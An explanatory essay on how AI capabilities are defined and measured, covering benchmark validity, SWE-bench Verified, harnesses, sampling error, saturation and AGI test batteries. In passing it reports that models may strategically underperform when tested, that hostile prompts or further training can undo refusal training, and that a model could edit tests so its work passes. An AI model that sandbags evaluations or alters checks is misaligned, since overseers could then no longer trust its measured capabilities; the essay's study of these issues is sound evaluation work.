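# Defining and measuring the capabilities of AI systems: task lists, general intelligence, professional exams and Goodhart's law

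## What it means to say that an AI system has a capability

An AI system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions. People assess capabilities mostly by giving a system tasks and counting its successes, though a test records only what the system did on one occasion. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments and buyers rely on them to judge risk and usefulness. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to act as assistants.

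OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a bar exam. The claim that a model can do law because it passed such an exam has four layers. The first is the answers the model gave to particular questions. The second is the score, which a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) produced by deciding which answers were successes, and someone then added up. The third is the capability, legal competence or something like it, which nobody can observe directly. The fourth is how someone uses the claim, as when a law firm gives the model its contracts. Each layer can be sound while the next one fails. The grader may mark a good essay as bad. A correct total may not show legal competence if the model had seen the questions before. And a model that knows plenty of law may not help a firm whose problem is getting facts from its clients.

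Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide benchmarks in much the same way, into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claims people base on the result. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but doubt claims that extend the result to logical reasoning in general.

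So a score is the starting point of an inference, and the inference needs a theory. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that nearly all AI evaluations assume the simplest theory available without saying so. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees in the early twentieth century, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

If measurement error averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability, a long enough test will recover the test-taker's ability, θ. This assumption does not hold for language models, because rewording a question, changing the format or altering the sampling settings can shift a model's results in a consistent direction, and adding more questions does not remove a consistent shift.

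### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define a model's capability. They start with a crude test, giving the model one task and seeing whether it succeeds, and then examine how the test fails. A program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a right answer, so success has to be reliable. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still fail in a badly lit room, so someone can perform poorly and still have the ability. Someone who has memorised the labels of a particular set of vases will sort them perfectly without being able to recognise a forgery.

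Harding and Sharadin's definition, which they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, answers all three problems. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of suitable tasks whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of sampling answers. Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do X when its output is best explained this way, but they leave open whether a model has anything like a will or an intention.

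An evaluator can check whether a model is trying, in this thin sense, to do X. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter for X, and only then. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked what 23 plus 34 is. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model gives the correct answer again, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change, so following the instruction explains the output better than addition does. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard such answers and count successes among the rest, but they warn that the evidence is weak when most of the answers are discarded.

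Some researchers already work this way. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who studied BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on new examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

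The main difficulty for the conditional analysis is models that cannot try. Developers train chat models on human ratings so that they refuse to do things such as write hate speech. On the conditional analysis, this training makes attempts rarer but leaves the success of any attempt roughly where it was. This fits the fact that a hostile prompt or a little further training easily brings the behaviour back. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say that the model can no longer write hate speech, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair, which requires that some action be practically open to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would typically end up doing X. For a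 text-only model, they measure openness by the probability of the texts that would carry out the action. This correctly implies that the perfectly trained model lacks the ability, but it also makes ability a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how improbable an action can be before it no longer counts as open.

The test for trying also has a more practical limit. For some skills, such as translation, almost any change to the wording matters, so evaluators cannot apply the half of the test that requires changes that don't matter. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may then have to look at the model's internal computation.

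### What follows from failing, and from passing

The educational testing models that Jo and Wilson describe allow for two kinds of misleading answer. A slip is a wrong answer from someone who has the skill, and a guess is a right answer from someone who lacks it, whether by luck or by a shortcut. If s is the probability of a slip and g is the probability of a guess, a failure is (1 − g)/s times as likely from a system without the skill as from a system with it, and a pass is (1 − s)/g times as likely from a system with the skill as from one without. If both probabilities are 0.05, each ratio is 19, so a pass and a failure are both informative. If clumsy prompting raises s to 0.6, the ratio for a failure drops to about 1.6, and failing is only weak evidence that the system lacks the skill. If leaked questions instead raise g to 0.8, the ratio for a pass drops to about 1.2, and passing is only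 weak evidence that the system has it.

The effort to keep s small is called elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools or extra training that get a model to show what it can do. Computing budget matters as much as wording. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with different budgets, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI also estimated that the best models could finish, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million.

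If a score is still rising as the computing budget grows, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. But on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A flat curve does not necessarily show the limit of a model's capability, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the evaluation procedure itself may stop the model from using a larger budget.

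For dangerous capabilities, an upper bound is more useful than a lower bound, because a regulator wants to know the most that a model could do in anyone's hands. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers' own evaluations can miss this maximum, because an outsider with a better set-up or more computing power may get further than the developer did, and a model may even underperform strategically when someone tests it.

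Academic papers often leave out details a reader needs to judge a claim about capability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers that evaluate language models and found 18,574. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper tested particular models in particular settings. Among full-text articles on models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they could not determine how many of the negative findings would hold up under a better attempt.

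The most common reason to distrust a pass is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Harding and Sharadin give the example of GPT-4 and a standard collection of cause-and-effect puzzles, which Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that the model had largely memorised. A score sets a lower bound on a capability only to the extent that the model used that capability to reach its answers, so a score on memorised puzzles is not a lower bound on causal reasoning.

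### A model and everything around it

At its core, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. The function can't take an exam until somebody adds a procedure for choosing tokens, some instructions and, for longer work, a harness, which is the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They acknowledge that this is a convention, and its consequences can look odd. For example, a model that can write malware keeps that ability when it is placed behind a perfect content filter, even though the product that contains both can't write malware.

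According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), people read the same score in three conflicting ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the product they might deploy. On one leaderboard, a single model's score varied by up to nearly 48 percentage points across harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives reason not to generalise from such cases. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points. Part of the large swings may also come from how the harness is connected to the benchmark, since in another study one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it had a full adapter.

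The harness seems to matter more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different harnesses. The score, which is higher when the rankings are more alike, runs from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.577. The paper sensibly advises testing a model in several harnesses before making a claim about it, and testing the product itself if the claim is about a product.

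Researchers also disagree about whether to test models under the same conditions when comparing them. Liang and colleagues (2022), who built the HELM collection of benchmarks, used the same prompts for every model because they saw prompting as part of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that identical conditions may handicap one model more than another, and that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best. Using the same prompts makes sense for claims about what an ordinary user will get, while tailoring the conditions to each model makes sense for claims about what the models could do.

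### Constructs, proxies and validity

AI researchers have recently borrowed terms for this kind of inference from psychologists, who have studied it for most of a century. A construct is what a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as legal competence or reasoning. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as the number of correct answers. A criterion is an outcome outside the test, such as job performance, that can be used to check the scores. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so the same exam may be valid for one purpose but not for another.

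The evidence comes in several kinds. Content validity requires a benchmark to cover the range of skills it is meant to measure. A benchmark of legal competence made up entirely of multiple-choice questions leaves out drafting. Criterion validity concerns outcomes, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it in particular to whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of a firm that chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. For that choice to make sense, models with higher reasoning scores should fill in tax forms more accurately. Convergent validity requires tests of the same construct to agree, so two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in a similar order. Discriminant validity requires tests of different constructs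 to give different results, so a benchmark for social bias should not rank models by how well they reason.

That last failure has happened with BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was more like the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than those from other bias benchmarks. An example from BBQ shows why. The model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may answer "John" either because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. When companies release a new commercial model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report.

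Desai and colleagues also found that knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, which suggests that the two groups do not measure separate things. However, they did not control for overall model strength, and the same pattern could appear if strong models tend to do well at everything.

Most benchmarks have had no such examination. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

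A disagreement about what a construct is underlies the practical neglect. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. For Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955, a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Freiesleben recommends this older view for language models because it does not require anyone to show that a model literally contains a faculty of reasoning. It does require test scores to fit the expected relations. In people, for example, reasoning goes along with working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests are bad or the human concept of reasoning does not fit the model. Freiesleben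 would suspect the tests first, though the scores alone cannot settle the question.

Evaluators define capabilities in two ways. Some use a task list, a set of specified tasks that represents the capability, and count how many the system completes. "Can do law" then means succeeding at the listed legal tasks, and the debate is about which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Others define a general ability, such as intelligence or skill at learning. Any task list only samples such an ability, so these evaluators have to explain what would count as evidence of it.

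## How a list of tasks becomes a score

To turn a list of tasks into a score, someone names a domain, picks tasks from it, writes a grader, chooses a harness and a number of attempts, and averages the results. Each step involves a choice that changes what the score means. SWE-bench Verified is a list of 500 programming tasks that AI developers adopted in 2024 as a standard measure of coding ability. It is a good example because its makers and critics have documented nearly all of these choices.

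### Naming the domain

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test models on real software engineering, because earlier coding benchmarks mostly posed self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. The benchmark covers one part of software engineering, resolving issues on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An issue is typically a bug report or a request for a new feature. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's entire code, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The score is therefore evidence of how well a model resolves issues. Reading it as a score for software engineering as a whole assumes that this ability extends to other parts of the work, such as designing new systems or working out what a customer needs.

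Other benchmarks often define their domain less clearly than this. For Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, 29 experts in machine learning and language processing filled in a standard questionnaire about each benchmark. In their assessment, 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a definition that most researchers would accept. These percentages are approximate because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

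### Choosing the tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular projects written in Python. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue and it changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests and required at least one to fail before the change and pass after it, which left 2,294 tasks. These filters make grading possible, but they also bias the list by excluding any issue whose fix can't be checked by running a program.

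OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a second round of filtering. OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks were unfair, and hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of them. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, such as a vague description or a test that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then picked 500 of the remainder, keeping as many of the time-consuming ones as it could.

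With the same harness, OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original list and 33.2% of the new one. Its score doubled because the list had changed. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. Developers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the original tasks within an hour, compared with more than 90% of the new ones. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had mostly removed impossible tasks.

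In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the final 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that five projects supply more than 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and reorganisations of existing code 4%. Only three tasks would take an engineer more than four hours. This mix is a by-product of filters that favour small, clearly described problems with tests attached, rather than a deliberate choice about what coding ability should consist of.

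A better way to get a representative list is to define the full set of possible tasks and draw from it at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their tasks. Many reuse existing material, which can introduce hidden regularities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on AIME questions would therefore not predict its success on the same problems with large numbers.

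### Writing the grader

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's edit by running tests that the model has not seen. Some tests check whether the edit resolves the issue; these failed before the human fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after the fix, and check that the edit has not broken anything else. The edit counts as a success only if every test passes, so a model that fixes most of a problem scores zero, the same as a model that does nothing.

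Automated tests are easy to run and give the same result every time, but programmers judge each other's work by a different standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from three of the 12 SWE-bench projects without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

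After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the edits that passed. Some of the rejected edits did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were correct but badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. Still, the same edits get quite different scores depending on whether they have to pass the tests or be accepted by the project. The score for acceptance is closer to what buyers need if they want to know how much human work a model will save.

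### Fixing the harness and the number of attempts

On this benchmark, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness, 63.2% in one with more tools and 63.7% in its developer's own. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

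Many of the decisions involved seem routine. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the ones it makes when it runs the benchmark. It tells the model not to edit the tests, because a model that renames a function and updates the tests to match would fail the hidden tests. It cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably much less. When Epoch AI overhauled its harness, computing environment and token limits in February 2026 and tested key models again, their scores rose significantly.

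The evaluator also has to decide how many times the model may try each task. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on all 500 tasks ten times in each of several set-ups, for 60,000 runs. Within a single set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Turning the randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs large models also introduces small differences. A gain of two points measured from one run of each model may therefore be due to chance.

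With several attempts per task, an evaluator can count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, or only if all of them do. If the model succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chances for k attempts are:

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all successes: pᵏ

DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts in the same harness, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the model would have solved about 88% at least once and fewer than 1% every time. The real figures are much closer together, so the model must solve some tasks reliably and others almost never.

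Which score to use should depend on what happens to a wrong answer. If a user can easily recognise success, for example by running a program, then one good attempt in five is enough and the failures waste only computing time. If nobody checks the work, or if a mistake does damage, consistency matters more. Devstral-2, the strongest model Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% all five times, in the harness that suited it better.

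The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. If a ten-step job fails whenever any step fails, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes that failures are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. The success rate will be higher if failures cluster in a few hard jobs or if the model corrects its own work. Evaluators can't tell from single-step scores, however accurate, whether either is true, so they have to test long jobs directly.

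### Averaging the results

The last step combines the results into one number. In general, the score is a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the success rate on tasks of type i, wᵢ is the weight of that type, and the weights add up to 1. SWE-bench Verified reports the percentage of tasks solved, which gives every task equal weight. Each type of task therefore has a weight equal to its share of the list, so Django tasks count for nearly half the score and new features for 9%.

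Suppose system A solves 90% of bug fixes and 40% of new features, while system B solves 65% of bug fixes and 70% of new features. The weight given to each kind of task determines which system scores higher.

| Weights (bug fixes / new features) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 70 / 30 | 75 | 66.5 |

B leads under equal weights and A leads under the 70/30 split. The lead switches when bug fixes have a weight of about 55%, so even a small disagreement about weights could change which system leads. A company that mostly maintains old software and one that mostly builds new products could look at the same results and reasonably buy different systems. If one system is better at every type of task, no set of weights can reverse the order, so it is worth publishing the results for each type along with the total.

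Benchmarks built from occupations can weight tasks by the working time or wages they account for, and indices that combine many benchmarks derive weights from the statistics of the scores. Counting every task once is the simplest approach, but it gives the most weight to the kinds of task that were easiest to collect.

An average also doesn't show which tasks a system solved. When Jimenez and colleagues told early models which files needed changing, Claude 2 solved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, solved 91. Yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama solved.

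### Sampling error

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks and weights, a score from a limited number of tasks is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the rate the system would achieve on the whole set. A system that solves 80% of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points, so the margin is about ±8 points. With 500 tasks, the margin is about ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

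Running each task several times reduces the error from the model's randomness but not the error from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, where the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, unlimited repetition would remove two thirds of the score's variance.

Two further corrections affect the margin of error, one widening it and the other narrowing it. Related tasks carry less information than independent ones, because a model that understands one Django issue is more likely to solve the next. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error. Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared task by task, which removes the chance variation they share from the choice of tasks. Suppose two models solve 80% and 76% of the same 500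 tasks. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the margin on the difference is about ±5.1 points, and the 4-point lead could be chance. If the models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about ±3.6 and the lead is statistically significant.

The error on a score needs to include the choice of tasks only when the claim goes beyond those tasks. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of a similar kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, the sampling of tasks adds error to a claim about which model is better at fixing bugs, but not to a claim about which is better at these 500 tasks.

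Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for such tests, reanalyses one public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant.

### Saturation

Sampling error becomes more of a problem as models improve, because the leaders' scores bunch together. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how common this is. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a benchmark, divide the gap by its standard error, and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

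R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear regularly in developers' reports. They found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 benchmarks, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

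The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of test questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. This makes the error much larger than in Miller's formula. For a 500-task benchmark whose first and fifth models score 80% and 77%, their index is 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. With the actual number of tasks it would be 0.26, which they class as low. In their own check, switching to the actual number left the order of the benchmarks nearly unchanged (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

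The index is also high when the leading models have similar scores, all far below perfect. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

They then analyzed several features of the benchmarks together and found that age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects on saturation. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Age alone had a weak effect that was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

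Benchmarks that ask for open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of answers. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation either, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy is useless. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age, which suggests that writing questions carefully may delay saturation.

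Scores on a benchmark can level off because models have mastered the task or because the benchmark is flawed. The best model solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks in 2023. By February 2026, the best score on the Verified list was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting the score because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in eight months, and OpenAI then examined that benchmark too.

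### What a list can support

Critics could make these complaints about SWE-bench Verified only because it is a list of tasks. Brand and Denain could count the Django tasks, METR could send the same edits to maintainers, and OpenAI could check the tests for tasks that models kept failing. Someone who thinks that new features deserve more weight can recalculate the score. Critics could not examine a claim that a model "codes like a senior engineer" in these ways. Repeating the same tasks with the same harness also lets researchers compare this year's model with last year's.

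These advantages depend on publication. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no ranking deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. But publishing every task makes leaks more likely, so benchmark makers have to give up some openness for security.

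A score on a list of tasks is evidence about other tasks only if someone can argue that the list is a fair sample of them. That argument is hard to make for SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a regularly updated alternative, counted 8,577 Python projects on GitHub with more than 1,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity. SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects, which were not chosen at random. Miller's error bars do not account for this, because they measure chance variation on the assumption that the sample was random. Adding more tasks from the same 12 projects would narrow the error bars without making the sample any fairer.

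A defender of the list could instead show that its unusual features make little difference, for example by testing the same models on recent issues from other randomly chosen projects and getting similar scores. Brand and Denain think a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. They do not extend this conclusion to software engineering as a whole, since most engineers work on private code that the models have never seen.

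## Inferring general ability from many tests

Scores on a list of tasks are evidence about similar tasks. To make broader claims, researchers compare scores across many lists. If the models that are best at fixing code are also best at geometry and at reading charts, one underlying ability may explain all three, and a model's scores would then be evidence about tasks that nobody has tested. Psychologists have reasoned this way about people for more than a century, and they still disagree about part of the inference.

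### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in mathematics, and even in telling musical pitches apart. He explained this with a general factor, which he called g, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Later researchers found positive correlations in nearly every broad set of mental tests.

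Factor analysis is the method for finding such dimensions. In its simplest form, it treats the standardised score x of person i on test j as a sum of two parts:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the person's position on the general factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The remainder uᵢⱼ covers luck and any skill that only this test requires. If the remainders are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The factor explains a share of each test's variance equal to the square of its loading, which gives 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. Half is also a fairly typical share for broad sets of tests given to people.

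The calculation shows that a common factor would produce correlations, but other causes could produce the same ones. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a large random selection of them. Any two tests will then share some abilities, so their scores will correlate, and factor analysis will produce a general factor. According to Freiesleben, most psychologists today accept a general factor as a coherent summary of the correlations, but whether it is real is still disputed.

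The most widely accepted classification of the narrower abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell separated reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, John Horn added further broad abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three layers. The bottom layer holds narrow abilities, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle layer holds broad ones, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top layer is the general factor, which Horn never accepted. The makers of most major intelligence tests have followed CHC theory since the late 1990s.

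### Giving AI systems a human test battery

One way to apply this work to AI is to test AI systems on the same set of abilities. People have talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 1997 without agreeing on what it is. Some define it by skill at learning new tasks, and others by the capacity to do most paid work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from CHC theory, adapt the tests that psychologists use for each, and give each ability a tenth of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

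| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

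Many of the questions in the battery are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means learning something new, such as the plot of a story or a user's correction, and keeping it. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what to test rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can do the testing by hand with the best materials available. This makes the battery harder to memorise than an ordinary benchmark, but two teams could reach different scores for the same model.

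The breakdown is more informative than the total. Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for memory. A geometric mean does not allow this. It multiplies the ten proportions p₁ to p₁₀ together and takes the tenth root:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 0%. Anyone who thinks that general intelligence requires at least some of every ability might welcome that result, but the geometric mean would also give a barely detectable improvement in one ability more weight than everything else the developers did. If GPT-5 scored just 1% on memory storage, its total would jump from 0% to about 39%, and at 10% it would be about 49%.

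In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati proposes a compromise. He averages over a range of means, from lenient ones that let strengths compensate for weaknesses to strict ones that don't, and GPT-5 scores about 24%. The same ten results therefore give 57%, 24% or 0%, depending on how far one ability can substitute for another. CHC theory doesn't settle how far that should be, because it describes how abilities vary together among people, and no healthy adult gets the maximum score in mathematics while being unable to retain anything new.

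The points GPT-5 missed could be easy or very hard to get, so its score of 57% also doesn't mean that it had covered 57% of the distance to AGI. The scores are old too. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since GPT-5.

### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of totals by not computing one. It too lists ten faculties, but it has separate entries for attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which is worth ten points in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing speed from that battery would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%, so the disagreement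 matters little for the total, but it shows that research on human cognition leaves the makers of such lists considerable freedom.

They also disagree about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability separately, so that a system cannot hide a missing ability behind a compensating strategy. Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can accomplish, and would test it with its built-in tools. If a model retains nothing between conversations but comes with software that saves notes and reads them back, they would count the notes as part of the system's memory. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence will depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

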